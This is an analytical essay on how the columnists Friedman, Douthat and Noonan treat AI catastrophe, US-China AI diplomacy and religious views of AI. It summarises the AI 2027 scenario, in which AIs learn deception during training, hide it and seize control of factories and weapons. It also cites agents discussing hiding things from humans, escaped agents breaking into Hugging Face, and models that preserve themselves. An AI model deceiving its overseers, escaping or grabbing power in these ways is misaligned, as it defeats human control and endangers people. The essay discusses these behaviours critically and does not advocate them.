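Even chips, which are easier to count than copies of a model, are hard to track. *Chips, spies and a lame duck*, a November 2026 interview with the China analyst Kaiser Kuo, discusses allegations that restricted Nvidia chips reached China through a company in Singapore. If the allegations are true, American officials lost track of goods they had restricted.

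Arms control has only ever required inspectors to catch serious violations in time to respond. They have a good chance of doing so with missiles because building a missile force takes years, but a government could copy an AI model and start using it in an afternoon.

### Claude Mythos and the common foe

In 2026 Friedman found a more immediate reason for cooperation. On 7 April Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview to about 40 companies but withheld it from the public because it was so good at finding software flaws. The company said the model had already found thousands of serious ones, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Friedman interrupted his coverage of the war with Iran to write about it, in a column that The San Juan Daily Star published as *Anthropic's restraint is a terrifying warning sign*.

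In The Nightly's copy of the column, *Anthropic has released a new AI model, Claude Mythos Preview* (2026), Friedman imagines children telling their mother that they took down the power grid after school. He also writes that superintelligent AI is arriving early, "at least in this area", though ability in one area does not make a system superintelligent. He insists that the announcement was not a publicity stunt, because technologists had told him about private talks between the companies and the Trump administration. Those talks suggest that the companies took the danger seriously, but the count of vulnerabilities came from Anthropic itself.

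The plan again came from Mundie, who said governments and companies should restrict the release of such models to responsible users, use the time gained to repair essential software, and then move critical services into protected parts of their networks.

A month later, shortly before Trump met Xi in Beijing, Friedman explained why China would want to help. In *The U.S. and China Have a Common Foe* (2026), Mundie says the two countries had spent years planting malware in each other's systems but had not used it to cause a blackout, because each knew the other could do the same. Such deterrence requires an enemy who can be identified and has something to lose, but "two guys in a cave" with a laptop, a satellite connection and the latest AI model may have no power grid to threaten. Friedman wanted the two governments to work with four American and three Chinese companies to keep such tools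 away from such attackers.

This is a better argument than the one about artificial hips because it requires much less trust. The United States and the Soviet Union both tried to keep nuclear weapons from other countries while building thousands for themselves. But Mundie's plan requires each government to decide whether the other counts as responsible. A tool that helps engineers find and close holes in a power company's software also helps spies find them. If the United States shared such a tool with China, it would help China close the holes that American intelligence uses, and perhaps show China where to look for holes in American software.

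Chinese state media liked the column. Global Times' *Two common enemies of China and the US* accepts Friedman's account of the danger and names supporters of Taiwanese independence as the other common enemy. Although an opinion piece isn't a negotiating position, this one suggests that Beijing might ask for something in return for cooperating on a threat it also faces.

### Friedman joins the slowdown camp

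Friedman's next major column on the subject appeared just before Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026. La Nación's Spanish version, *Controlar la IA es ahora más importante que la rivalidad*, is dated 23 September. In an English copy, *It's Time to Cry Wolf Over AI*, Friedman says he would rather be remembered as the boy who cried wolf when no wolf came than as someone the wolf ate.

In 2025 Friedman had accepted that neither country would want to impose limits that slowed its AI industry, but he now wanted to slow AI down until people were sure they could control it. He was also no longer confident that the rivals would have no choice but to collaborate. He wrote that there was so much at stake and so little trust that deep collaboration "would take a miracle".

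Much of the column is about Washington. Friedman thought Trump governed by social media post and was unsuited to the sustained work that AI safety requires. Friedman's colleagues had reported that Trump called fears of mass extinction a "hoax" because he worried that a slowdown in AI would cause a market crash and a recession. Friedman had more faith in the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, who had ruled out a "liability shield" for AI companies and was already talking to the Chinese.

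### How much rests on Mundie

Friedman wrote in 2025 that he had relied heavily on Mundie's thinking and considered him a partner in forming the thesis. In the Harris column he disclosed that Mundie still advised Microsoft and was about to publish *Genesis*, a book on AI written with Henry Kissinger and the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. Although Microsoft has a large stake in how governments regulate AI, nothing suggests that Mundie shaped the proposal to suit the company, and a compulsory adjudicator in every product would cost it money.

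The bigger problem is that Mundie diagnosed the danger, designed the remedy, ran the experiment with the fables and judged that it had gone well. He also told Friedman what the Chinese think. *Existential AI Threat Friedman Warns About is Craig Mundie*, a post on the personal blog flyingpenguin, complains that Friedman can't evaluate his tutor because he can't evaluate the subject. It also lists products that it says Mundie got wrong, including WebTV and Windows CE. Old product failures are weak evidence about whether he is right about AI. But the post is right that Friedman can't check what Mundie tells him, so the same idea repeated in five of Friedman's columns still represents one opinion.

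In September 2026 Friedman quoted a second adviser at length. Eric Beinhocker, who directs the Institute for New Economic Thinking at Oxford's Martin School, told him that the latest models could improve, copy and preserve themselves, and called this "Darwin in silicon". Beinhocker's expertise is in economics, so he doesn't supply the missing technical check. He also disagrees with Mundie on the basic question of human supervision. Beinhocker wants a human in the loop whenever AI controls a robot, drone or vehicle, until its makers can guarantee its behaviour, but Mundie had told Friedman's readers that humans were already too slow to supervise a drone fleet. Friedman doesn't mention the conflict.

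Mundie bases his account of Chinese opinion on a dialogue between American and Chinese experts in which he takes part. He often senses that the Chinese participants worry more about AI's dangers than many people in American industry or government do. *Mandate of AI*, based on visits to almost every major Chinese laboratory over nine days, describes researchers as absorbed in the technology and much less inclined than their Silicon Valley counterparts to think about the fate of humanity. Both accounts may be right, since Mundie was talking to people who had agreed to discuss AI's risks, while *Mandate of AI* describes people who build it.

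### The case for winning first

Many American writers on China would rather the United States secure a lead in AI than negotiate over it. Arthur Herman, writing for the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, describes China's AI effort as centralised, regimented and devoted to a larger political agenda, while American companies chase market share. Colin Kahl said on a Carnegie Endowment podcast that if China dominated AI, it would embed the Communist Party's values in systems the rest of the world used. In *China is not our peer* (2026), published in the Washington Examiner days after Xi's visit, David Harsanyi argues that the two countries are not equals, at least while America keeps its economy free.

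The dispute is partly about what each government wants most. In a simple model, each can either race or hold back. If each would most like to race while the other holds back, they are in a prisoner's dilemma. Both will cheat when they can, so a treaty works only as well as its inspectors can detect cheating. But if each thinks an uncontrollable AI would ruin the winner too, each will prefer to hold back as long as the other does. This is a stag hunt, named after hunters who can catch a stag only if nobody runs off after a hare, and reassurance can be enough to get both sides to hold back. Friedman writes as though the two countries are in a stag hunt, while those who want to win first write as though they are in a prisoner's dilemma.

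According to Asia Society, Chinese laboratories define AGI as something "smart enough to do human work", and people who expect that have little reason to fear a new species. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Douthat in *China Doesn't Worry About A.I. Like We Do* that it is hard to call the contest a race because the two countries have such different goals. That weakens the case for hurrying, but it also weakens Friedman's hope that fear will bring the two sides together. If Trump really thinks extinction is a hoax, the American government isn't seeking cooperation either.

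Friedman has to assume that Chinese leaders will keep an agreement even though nobody can reliably detect violations. The record is discouraging. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, but Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, recalls in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (2026) that even such an obvious point was not easy to settle with Beijing.

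People who want America to win first have to assume China can't soon copy or steal whatever gives America its lead, and won't do anything desperate as it falls behind. They also have to assume the winning system will obey its owners. If Hubinger is right that nobody yet has a plan for aligning superintelligence, the first country to build it could lose control of it.

Catherine Thorbecke, a Bloomberg columnist, points out in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (2026) that AI executives cite China as the reason they can't stop racing, although the fiercest pressure on them seems to come from each other. If she is right, a treaty with Beijing would leave much of the problem unsolved. Friedman expects the danger of AI to improve relations between the two countries, but *To Blunt the Threat of Harm From AI*, an essay excerpted by Russia Matters, suggests that they may have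 to improve relations before they can deal with the danger.

### The September summit

Friedman had already said that he would stand down when the United States and China began jointly defending water systems, power grids and the internet. He would be relieved only when the two countries and their companies drew up a long-term plan to stop AI systems from autonomously causing catastrophes.

Trump and Xi agreed to less than that. According to Axios, Washington announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with another exchange due by November. The Express Tribune reported that the Chinese statement called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

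An incident channel would be useful if escaped American AI agents broke into a Chinese power company, as OpenAI's broke into Hugging Face, because Beijing would need to know quickly that it wasn't an act of war. But the channel would help only if each government were willing to report its own companies' embarrassing mistakes to its main rival, and it would not prevent the break-in.

The outcome therefore modestly supports the claim that the rivals have something to discuss, but it is not yet evidence that either will accept limits on what it builds. It fits the forecast that Gewirtz and Sheehan (2026) had made a week earlier in *How to Make the U.S.-China AI Race Less Dangerous*, that neither country was ready to slow down but they had plenty to talk about. Friedman's column can't have influenced the outcome much, since it appeared about a day before the leaders met and described talks that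 were already under way. He was not alone in asking, since another opinion piece, *Tech insiders are building bunkers* in the Washington Examiner, had urged Trump to negotiate an AI treaty.

After the summit, Gina Raimondo, Biden's commerce secretary, argued in *Why the U.S. Must Simultaneously Compete—and Cooperate—With China on AI* (2026) that the United States should do both. In *How To Manage Tech Competition with China*, Michael McFaul, a former ambassador to Russia, proposes a "Goldilocks solution" that combines trade, research contacts and restrictions on sensitive technology.

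After a trip through five Chinese cities, from Beijing to Shenzhen, Friedman wrote another column, which El País of Uruguay ran in November as *El gran cambio que se viene en las relaciones USA-China* (2026). He now expected both countries to grasp the full scale of AI in 2027. According to Global Times' *What is the real variable in China-US ties in the AI era?*, he predicted a "perfect AI storm" that would force them to discuss regulation, and advised the United States to "rebuild its leverage" in the meantime by governing seriously and making products that could compete on cost.

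The senior People's Daily editor who wrote that account thought Friedman had asked the right question but given the wrong answer. He saw rebuilding leverage as the old ambition to overpower China, and thought cooperation would have to begin with Washington treating Beijing as an equal. He suggested starting with specific tasks, such as testing models for safety and fighting cybercrime together.

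## Ross Douthat and religious conservative views of AI catastrophe

Ross Douthat was no better able than Friedman to check what engineers told him about AI, but he did not rely on a single adviser. Within nine months he interviewed a forecaster who thought AI might kill everyone, an investor who distrusted people who gave such warnings, and the head of a company building AI.

Douthat is a Catholic and political conservative who became a Times columnist in 2009. In early 2025 he published *Believe: Why Everyone Should Be Religious*. In *Ross Douthat on Why Religion Makes More Sense Than You Think*, Cowen (2025) asked him about the book and why he was less apocalyptic than the investor Peter Thiel about the Antichrist. Klein had already borrowed Douthat's image of programmers casting a summoning spell. Douthat was therefore used to treating the end of the world as something a sensible person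 might discuss, and he treated forecasts about AI the same way.

### Kokotajlo's forecast

Kokotajlo had left OpenAI because he no longer trusted it to behave responsibly. In *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse* (Douthat, 2025), he went through the *AI 2027* scenario step by step. Companies first train AI agents to complete tasks on their own, like remote employees. By early 2027 the agents can replace software engineers, which speeds up AI research. They then take over the research, and the progress from systems much like today's to superintelligence takes a year or less. Kokotajlo said this was only one possible future and that his best guess had already moved to 2028, a delay Douthat welcomed.

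The danger in the scenario comes from training. The company grades its AIs on how impressive their research is and adds some training in honesty, but it can penalise only the lies it catches. The AIs end up with whatever goals earned good grades, probably including success at research and appearing to be good. In the third quarter of 2027, the company's staff find signs of deception and must choose between a quick fix and a thorough one. If they choose the quick fix, the signs disappear but the problem remains. Competition with China then leads the government to give the AIs more and more control over factories and weapons, and the AIs kill everyone once they no longer need to pretend.

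If the company slows down and fixes the problem, the machines obey their owners and almost nobody has a job. Douthat thought this future was incompatible with representative democracy as Americans know it, because a few AI experts and a few people in Washington would run everything. Kokotajlo thought it could be worse, since power would belong to whoever owned the one to three "armies" of superintelligences. He took some hope from the United States Army, which is a strict hierarchy under democratic control. But a general who attempts a coup needs thousands of soldiers to go along, and some may refuse, a safeguard that an army of perfectly obedient machines would remove.

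### Douthat's doubts

Douthat was most sceptical about the speed. He had written about zoning, and he pointed out that a superintelligence with a perfect design for a robot factory would still need land and suppliers. He would bet on five to ten years between designing a robot plumber and building large numbers of factories to make them. Kokotajlo expected governments to set up special zones without red tape, since no president would want to wait ten years while China took one year. He also noted that American car factories had switched to making bombers within a couple of years during the Second World War, and thought superintelligences could make a similar switch in perhaps six months.

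Douthat also thought people might prefer human workers. He suggested that a robot plumber might never be much better than a human one, and that he would still hire a human research assistant even if the best AI models were better in some respects. Kokotajlo replied that a transformation taking five years instead of one would not help much if the AIs were deceiving the White House the whole time.

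These obstacles are real, but they apply mainly to the later part of the scenario. Zoning rules and customers' preference for humans would not stop AI systems from taking over coding and research inside a company's own computers. Kokotajlo's answer also has a weakness, because it depends on nobody catching the AIs during those five years. A longer transition would give the AIs more chances to make a mistake and outsiders more time to notice one.

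Douthat then asked how much intelligence can achieve. An AI that was slightly better than an advertising agency at selling Coca-Cola would be impressive, he said, but it could not control a democracy. Kokotajlo agreed completely, and said that forecasters had to estimate separately how much power each ability would bring in the real world. This concession means that no general argument about superintelligence can establish that it would win, because the case has to be made separately for weapons, factories and persuasion.

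The two also discussed hallucination, the tendency of language models to make things up. The Times had reported that some newer models were better at mathematics but hallucinated more, and Douthat hoped such trade-offs would limit progress. Kokotajlo thought most hallucinations were mistakes. He was more concerned about cases with evidence that a model knew a statement was false, and he was glad companies were seeing these while they still had a couple of years to find a lasting fix.

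Douthat knew more about politics than his guest, Kokotajlo, and made his most useful point about regulation. He said governments are very bad at regulating against problems nobody has yet experienced, so someone who wanted limits on AI might, in an odd way, have to root for a smaller disaster first. Kokotajlo would not hope for deaths, but he agreed about the politics. He feared that the first serious disaster might leave no chance to learn from it, a concern Klein and Piper had discussed in 2023.

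The Hugging Face break-in a year later was a mild version of the event Douthat had imagined, though it killed nobody. *The Left Is Right About AI*, in The American Conservative, argues that the break-in left people less able to deal with the danger, and describes a developing consensus on the right that "AI doomerism" is "dumb if not dastardly". Two of the magazine's senior editors are worried about AI, while its executive director is on the other side. A small disaster may not lead to regulation if people already associate worry about AI with one party.

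In *Will A.I. dominate everything by 2027?*, a Times newsletter published the day after the interview, Douthat (2025) said he was not moving his family to an Alaskan bunker, but gave three reasons for taking Kokotajlo's forecast seriously. First, aggressive predictions about AI, including one Kokotajlo had made in 2021, had tended to be better guides than cautious ones. Second, slower progress would still bring milder versions of the same problems, a growing sense of human obsolescence and the possibility of a great disaster. Third, many of the people running the industry shared these radical visions, which was worth knowing even if they were deluded.

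Only the record of past predictions is evidence that the forecast is true, and it is limited. Podcasts rarely invite forecasters whose earlier predictions failed, so the ones a columnist meets will tend to have good records. Correctly predicting what AI can do is also little evidence that someone can predict whether AI will turn on people. Douthat's point about the industry's leaders is the hardest to dispute because it concerns beliefs they state openly. A reporter covering a government run by people who expect the Second Coming needs to know about that belief, whatever she thinks of their theology.

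### Thiel, Amodei and the survival of the human race

Kokotajlo also confirmed Douthat's suspicion that some people in AI would accept the end of humanity if a superintelligence went on to colonise the galaxy. The next month, in June 2025, Douthat interviewed Thiel, who co-founded PayPal and the data company Palantir and talks about technology in Christian terms. Douthat asked him whether the human race should survive. Thiel hesitated for so long that Douthat remarked on it, and then said yes.

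Techdirt's *Ideas Without Love* treats the pause as proof that Thiel "loves ideas more than people", but a pause is weak evidence for that. Thiel hopes technology will radically change human bodies and lives, so he may have been wondering who would count as human. The question was still a good one, because someone who thinks survival matters only if people remain recognisably human would want different limits on AI from someone who would welcome merging with machines.

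Thiel also gave Douthat a religious argument against warnings of catastrophe. He thought the Antichrist would come to power by talking constantly about Armageddon and existential risk, and would offer a world government as protection. Douthat answered that such a ruler might well use the military and surveillance technology Thiel had invested in. A tyrant can exploit a true warning as easily as a false one, so Thiel's argument doesn't show that AI is safe, but there is a problem with the remedy. Klein called for "a collective, enforceable decision" to slow AI without saying who would enforce it, and anyone able to stop every laboratory in the world would have a great deal of power.

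In February 2026 Douthat interviewed Dario Amodei. New Savanna's *Claude's constitution and other matters AI* (2026) reproduces his introduction, in which he asked whether the "lords of artificial intelligence" are on the side of the human race. He described Amodei as something of a utopian about AI's benefits who also saw grave dangers. The chapters of the podcast version, Douthat's *Anthropic's Chief on A.I.*, run from the promise of AI through white-collar job losses and robots to the possibility that a system goes rogue. The episode takes its title from Amodei's remark that "we don't know if the models are conscious".

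They ended by discussing Claude's constitution, which sets out the values Anthropic wants its model to have. Douthat had discussed with Kokotajlo who decides what a superintelligence will do, and the constitution was a practical instance of that question. A national constitution limits the people in power partly because they can't easily rewrite it, but Anthropic wrote Claude's constitution and can revise it. The document is therefore better evidence of the company's intentions than of any limit on its power. Douthat also questioned Vice President J. D. Vance, who had more formal authority over AI companies.

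### Reports from the New World

*AI is to future as new world was to 16th century Europe* (Douthat, 2026), which Douthat wrote shortly before the Amodei interview, is the column that best explains how he thinks about AI. In it, he describes how a history of the Spanish conquests made him think about the early 1500s, when Europeans knew the Americas existed but not what they were. The "Indies" might be a group of islands, an unknown continent, or a place with dragons and a Fountain of Youth. People who stayed in Europe had to rely on reports from adventurers, who had a strong reason to exaggerate the riches because they needed money for the next voyage.

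Douthat compared his position to that of Europeans in 1500 trying to judge what the discovery of the Americas would mean. He was a "noncoder" who lived far from the Bay Area, and his sources contradicted one another. Some compared AI to the internet, a valuable discovery that would leave most of life as it was. Others expected a change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, and a third group expected people to merge with machines or be killed by them. He wrote that the middle view had proved right about the Americas, but that nobody could have been certain of it in 1500 and AI might turn out differently. He told readers to pay attention but admitted he could not tell them what to do.

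Read and AI Now had argued that interested sources deserve less trust. Douthat accepts this about the explorers, but he adds that people who lie about the gold may still have found land. Interested parties are usually the first to arrive, so a reader who discounts all their reports will miss a real discovery. It is better to look for reports that required a sacrifice from the traveller, or for objects brought home that anyone can examine. In *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony*, Singal, another journalist trying to judge experts who disagree, gives an example from the autumn of 2026, when OpenAI had just decided not to release its latest model because of safety concerns. Giving up a product launch is better evidence than giving an interview, although outsiders still have to take the company's word for the reason.

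Douthat's own example was weaker. He pointed doubters to Moltbook, a forum where AI agents debated consciousness, invented religions and discussed hiding things from humans. As with Sydney, these conversations don't establish that the programs had any plans. The forum showed that agents could keep a strange conversation going, but it was poor evidence of what they would do with real power.

Another problem with the comparison is that Douthat judges the discovery from Europe's point of view, where it changed the world "without changing the fundamentals of human existence". He touches on the other side only briefly, when he says that some decisions made after Columbus were morally disastrous. In many parts of the Americas, diseases and conquerors from Europe killed most of the people already living there. Those who fear superintelligence think humanity is in the position of those people, facing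 newcomers with abilities it does not understand. On that reading, the apocalyptic prediction came true in the Americas, and the middle view looks correct only from Europe.

Another religious writer was much less patient with that winter's excitement about AI. *About that viral AI article*, published in Digital Liturgies, compares predictions about AI to the claim, repeated every four years, that the next election will decide whether America survives. The writer, a book editor, believes that digital life tilts people away from the way they were created to live. When friends ask whether he has seen what the latest models can do, he answers that this is like showing him how efficient a Glock is when he laments violence.

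He has a reasonable objection to living in the world the AI companies want, and improving the models won't resolve it. But that objection doesn't establish whether AI is dangerous. If anything, it gives him good reason to find out how capable the technology is.

### Keeping the human race in charge

Readers of the New World column asked Douthat what paying attention to AI should involve. He offered the left suggestions in a column that the Australian site The Nightly ran as *The left need sharper AI politics* (Douthat). He thought the left's objections, mostly about data centres' use of water and energy or about useless technology in the hands of plutocrats, did not amount to a programme. The columnist Freddie deBoer had told him that people would notice a truly big change without being shouted at. Douthat answered that the change might arrive as a flood, and that people should think about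 it beforehand.

Douthat wanted the left to decide whether it would rather protect human jobs or tax the machines' output and give everyone an income. He expected job protection to involve a good deal of crude self-interest, with public-sector unions trying to keep AI out. But he also saw a more serious case for it, because keeping people in their jobs would preserve human control and hedge against a rogue AI. Requiring employers to keep expensive human workers would slow the gradual loss of control that Klein later described, but only if those workers could understand and overrule the machines, which a union contract doesn't guarantee.

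Douthat asked whether the left was willing to defend human beings as exceptional. He argued that several strands of left-wing thought had weakened the idea, including the environmentalist view of people as a cancer on the planet and the materialist denial of the soul. He asked why human agency should come before machine efficiency if there is no fixed human nature and no immaterial self.

A secular reader can answer that people matter because they can suffer and have plans and attachments, and that a future that ignored these would be bad for them whether or not they have souls. This answer is less secure than Douthat's in one respect, because a machine that could also suffer and make plans would have a moral claim too, and enough machines might have a larger claim than humanity. Someone who thinks people matter because they have souls can reject that argument if he is confident that machines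 don't have them.

### Souls and machines

Douthat was less confident about what machines are in *Metaphysical flux*, a column that other newspapers carried in May 2026. It concerns the biologist and atheist Richard Dawkins, who had written about his long conversations with Claude, which he called "Claudia". Many people mocked Dawkins for falling for its flattery, but Douthat thought he had raised a serious problem for materialists. If Claudia is conscious, engineers have made a mind without knowing what consciousness is or where it comes from. If it isn't, intelligence evidently does not require consciousness, and it is hard to see why consciousness evolved.

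A year earlier, Douthat had suggested to Kokotajlo that a conscious AI would be more likely to form its own idea of its destiny and wipe people out. Kokotajlo had replied that if consciousness means the ability to reflect on one's own mistakes, companies will train AI to have it, because difficult work requires it. He left the question of whether any real experience lies behind the behaviour to philosophers. *Metaphysical flux* moves Douthat closer to this view, since it takes seriously the idea of a highly capable machine without conscious experience. Such a machine might have no opinions about its destiny and still be very dangerous.

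Some religious writers dismiss the risk of AI catastrophe on the grounds that machines have no souls. The Blaze's *The doomer delusion* (2026) recommends "spiritual sanity, not policy panic" and accuses people who fear extinction of the same kind of mistake as Dawkins, who wondered whether a machine had an inner life. But the argument for fearing extinction, even as the column summarises it, does not require a machine to have an inner life.

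Scalia makes a better religious argument in *AI*, a column for the Catholic newspaper The Dialog. She was responding to a Times report about religious scholars who had met Anthropic staff to discuss whether they could help give AI a moral sense. Scalia thinks no machine will ever have a conscience, and that people who think they can make one are repeating the mistake of Adam and Eve, who believed they could be "like God". She points out that inventors don't fully understand their own motives, let alone what they have made. She sees AI as humanity in new packaging and thinks nobody should trust it with justice or mercy.

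Her reason is that moral judgement depends on intention, which can make the same killing a murder or an accident. This is a strong reason to keep machines from sentencing criminals, but it has less to do with extinction, because a machine without intentions can still cause deaths. Her remark about inventors does support the worry about misalignment. If the builders can't fully explain what they want, they will have trouble building it into a machine, and the machine may learn their vices from the same data.

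The people building AI also haven't settled what exactly would have a conscience. *Romancing the Machine* (Peter, 2026) begins with a friend who asked an Anthropic researcher whether Claude was conscious. The researcher asked whether he meant a single session or all of them together. The Christian idea of a soul, which belongs to one person with one life, gives little guidance about a program that runs thousands of conversations at once.

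### Idols and prophets

The biblical writers wrote a good deal about people who make something and then obey it. Psalm 115 mocks idols that have mouths but can't speak and eyes but can't see, and warns that those who make them will become like them. A chatbot can answer, which makes the temptation to obey it stronger. Douthat expects many people to treat powerful AI as the ancients treated an oracle, unsure what it is but in awe of it. If a government felt that way about its AI adviser, it might approve one recommendation after another without asking for reasons. The AIs in Kokotajlo's scenario gain control of factories and weapons in much the same way, by impressing the president with their forecasts.

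The Book of Deuteronomy says that a prophet whose prediction doesn't come true was not speaking for God. *Will AI Kill Us All?*, in The American Conservative, applies a similar test without the theology. Its writer grew up practising for a Soviet attack under a flimsy school desk, later heard about nuclear winter, and then watched the deadlines for climate catastrophe pass. He is worried about AI because so many people who know more than he does are worried, but he says that after the pandemic nobody will take scientists at their word and that "would-be prophets" must be more specific.

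Douthat's caution is understandable, but a history of false alarms is weaker evidence about extinction than about most things. People can look back on warnings of human extinction only if humanity has survived, so they will find that every past warning was wrong, even if several disasters were narrowly avoided. A warning can also look false because it worked. In the Book of Jonah, Jonah tells the people of Nineveh that their city will fall in forty days, they repent, God spares them, and Jonah is furious. Kokotajlo, by contrast, told Douthat as they said goodbye that he hoped to be very wrong.

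That defence could excuse any failed prophecy, so it is fair to ask for specifics. Kokotajlo mostly provides them, unlike Thiel, who gives no such dates for the Antichrist. Kokotajlo gave a date by which AI should be able to replace programmers and another by which it should have automated AI research, and either prediction can be proved wrong before any catastrophe.

When Douthat wrote about Dawkins, he was waiting for Pope Leo XIV's encyclical on AI, which he jokingly called the definitive word. The encyclical, a formal papal letter setting out Catholic teaching, is titled *Magnifica Humanitas*. Anthropic's attempts to learn from religious leaders included consultations on it, according to thezvi's *AI #189*. At least one close reader has found no discussion of extinction in the encyclical. Such an omission would not be surprising, because the objections that Douthat and Scalia raise apply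 even if AI never kills anyone. But it leaves Catholics who share Kokotajlo's fears without direct guidance on whether the Church should support a halt.

Anti-abortion campaigners lost badly in state ballot measures in November 2026. *It's Time for Pro-Lifers to Engage the AI Revolution* (Camosy 2026) urged them to take up the issue of AI as well. They have long argued that a human life does not become more valuable as its abilities grow. Their opponents dispute how that principle applies to an embryo, but everyone would need some version of it if machines became more capable than any living person. Peggy Noonan, who has also used religious language about AI, raised related concerns in The Wall Street Journal.

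## Peggy Noonan and the gap between columnists and editorial boards

Peggy Noonan wrote speeches for Ronald Reagan before she became a columnist at The Wall Street Journal, whose editorial page sums up its philosophy as "free markets and free people". In the spring of 2023 she called in her column for a halt of several years to advanced AI development. Three years later, in an editorial about AI, the Journal's editorial board criticised the Pope for putting too much faith in the state.

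### "Pause it for a few years"

In March 2023, Noonan responded to the Future of Life Institute's open letter calling for a six-month pause. In *A Six-Month AI Pause?*, she argued that six months would not be enough. She wanted "a few years" and suggested a "World Congress" to discuss what to do next. She agreed with the signatories that moral decisions about AI should not be left to unelected technology leaders.

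One of Noonan's reasons was how much could go wrong. Geoffrey Hinton had just told CBS News it was "not inconceivable" that AI could wipe out humanity, and Henry Kissinger had asked in the Journal what would happen if people could not completely control it. She called Roose's conversation with Sydney the breakthrough moment in AI anxiety. She repeated the chatbot's lines about wanting to be free and powerful, but didn't share Klein's suspicion that Roose had more or less prompted them.

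Noonan's other reason was that the men who had built the internet companies would now set the moral limits on AI, simply because they were making it. She cited the Journal's reporting that Facebook knew Instagram was toxic for some teenage girls, kept the research secret and changed almost nothing. She thought Silicon Valley's leaders were morally shallow as a group and that some were sociopaths.

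These two reasons don't fit together well. Noonan writes that AI's complexity "defeats control" and that its creators don't fully understand it, but also that AI will be "as benign or malignant as its creators". If the creators can't control what a system learns, their good character won't reliably make it benign. Replacing Mark Zuckerberg with someone wiser would therefore not remove the danger of misalignment.

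Noonan's point about character is more useful for judging whether companies will report their findings honestly. A company that hid research on teenagers' mental health might also hide a test in which its model tried to escape. That is a good reason to make companies disclose their test results, whatever one thinks of their executives.

Noonan's longer pause would also be harder to maintain than the letter's, because laboratories would have more to gain by cheating. Ignoring a three-year pause might give a laboratory a decisive lead, rather than the modest one it would gain by ignoring a six-month pause. She didn't say who would enforce her pause or what would end it. The letter at least gave a condition, which she quoted, that development should resume only once it was clear that the effects would be positive and the risks manageable.

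### Biting the apple

In April, Noonan gave the same distrust a religious form in *Artificial Intelligence in the Garden of Eden*. Apple's logo, an apple with a bite taken out of it, had always reminded her of Adam and Eve. Steve Jobs had told his biographer that without the bite it looked like a cherry, but Noonan wondered whether the collective unconscious, Carl Jung's term for a store of symbols that whole societies share, had played a part. She wrote that developing AI "is biting the apple" and that something bad was going to happen. She believed the people creating and funding it wanted to be God, possibly without knowing it.

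Nobody can test a claim about what an industry unconsciously wants, and a logo from the 1970s is poor evidence of what AI researchers wanted in 2023. But Noonan also had more ordinary evidence. The investor Ian Hogarth had written in the Financial Times that week about "God-like AI" and said most people in the field understood that it might destroy the human race. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, had boasted that his new Bing would make Google dance. Noonan quoted Yudkowsky's reply that the head of Microsoft would not talk that way "in a sane world". Nadella's remark shows that he was enjoying a race that other people thought might end in disaster, which is worrying even if he has no wish to be God.

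Douthat also made religious comparisons, but he used them to ask what AI would turn out to be, while Noonan was more interested in the sin of the people making it. Her approach suits a columnist who can't judge the engineering but has spent decades observing powerful people. However, AI developers' pride doesn't show how likely a catastrophe is, since proud people have also built plenty of harmless things.

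Noonan said that whenever she argued for stopping AI, somebody brought up China. She answered that if China killed people and harvested their organs, Americans would not feel obliged to do the same. The comparison works for anyone who thinks building advanced AI is wrong in itself, but it doesn't answer those who fear that a Chinese lead would leave Americans at Beijing's mercy, because refusing to harvest organs doesn't make a country less secure. Friedman's later case for negotiation rested on a better answer, that an uncontrollable AI would ruin the winner too.

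Defenders of free markets objected to the column. RealClearMarkets' *Contra Peggy Noonan, There Are No Business "Gods"* (2023) argues that nobody in Silicon Valley is a god, because success there doesn't last. It cites Apple, which went public in 1980 in the biggest offering since Ford's and was close to bankruptcy less than 17 years later. Noonan, however, had said only that people in Silicon Valley wanted to be gods. The reply is still a fair answer to the fear that today's companies will dominate forever, unless one of them builds a system that ends competition. It is less relevant to accidents, because a failing company can still cause one and may take more risks as it gets desperate.

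New Ideal, the journal of the Ayn Rand Institute, treated her column as an example of an archaic attitude to technology that gives no rational grounds for pessimism. The journal's writer worried more about hackers and trusted that other people were already working on defences. Churches were more receptive, and Preaching Today's *A.I. in the Garden of Eden* offered pastors the passage about the apple as a sermon illustration.

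### From the builders to the president

By September 2026 Noonan's distrust seems to have extended to politicians. Mint's *Trump is in denial about AI's danger*, a column about that month's United Nations General Assembly, is very much hers in style and argument. Trump had told the assembly that the people warning about AI were the same ones who had predicted that global warming would kill everybody within 12 years. The column calls this "the biggest political self-own of our time" because Trump had publicly bet that nothing would go wrong, and everyone would know whom to blame if something did.

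The column also introduces the idea of "AI Theater", by analogy with airport searches that reassure passengers but don't stop a sophisticated terrorist. Executives give warnings and officials announce frameworks, but neither keeps up with the laboratories. Companies get credit for requesting regulation they know won't come. The World Congress that Noonan proposed in 2023 could easily become AI Theater too.

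Noonan once told a video call of AI professionals, "You are going to cure cancer and blow up the world", and they smiled and nodded instead of protesting. She proposes that companies should perhaps sell their products only after guaranteeing that they're safe. Hinton had made a similar proposal on CNN that week, comparing AI with drugs, which companies can't sell in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration approves them. Hinton's version is more workable, because the agency asks for trials and weighs a drug's benefits against its risks instead of asking for a guarantee. But like Huang's rule against releasing unsafe products, neither version would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in.

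Noonan is impatient with the idea that the heads of the AI companies can't agree on a joint safety regime because they dislike each other, writing, "This isn't seventh grade." That is a fair response to their personal feelings, but they would face the same competitive pressure even if they were friends.

In *The Case for a Historic Wave*, published on 5 November, Noonan (2026) counted AI among the issues in the midterm elections, as "another dollop of existential dread" on top of inflation and corruption. Three weeks earlier, in *History Raises Its Eyebrows at the Week in AI*, she had asked what AI was invented to do. She recalled a man in Kansas who turned up his car's air conditioning on a pleasant summer morning and, when she asked why Americans do this, answered, "Because we can." She thought AI was invented for the same reason, and that talk of cures hid a desire for wealth and power,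 along with the pleasure scientists take in an elegant answer to a hard problem.

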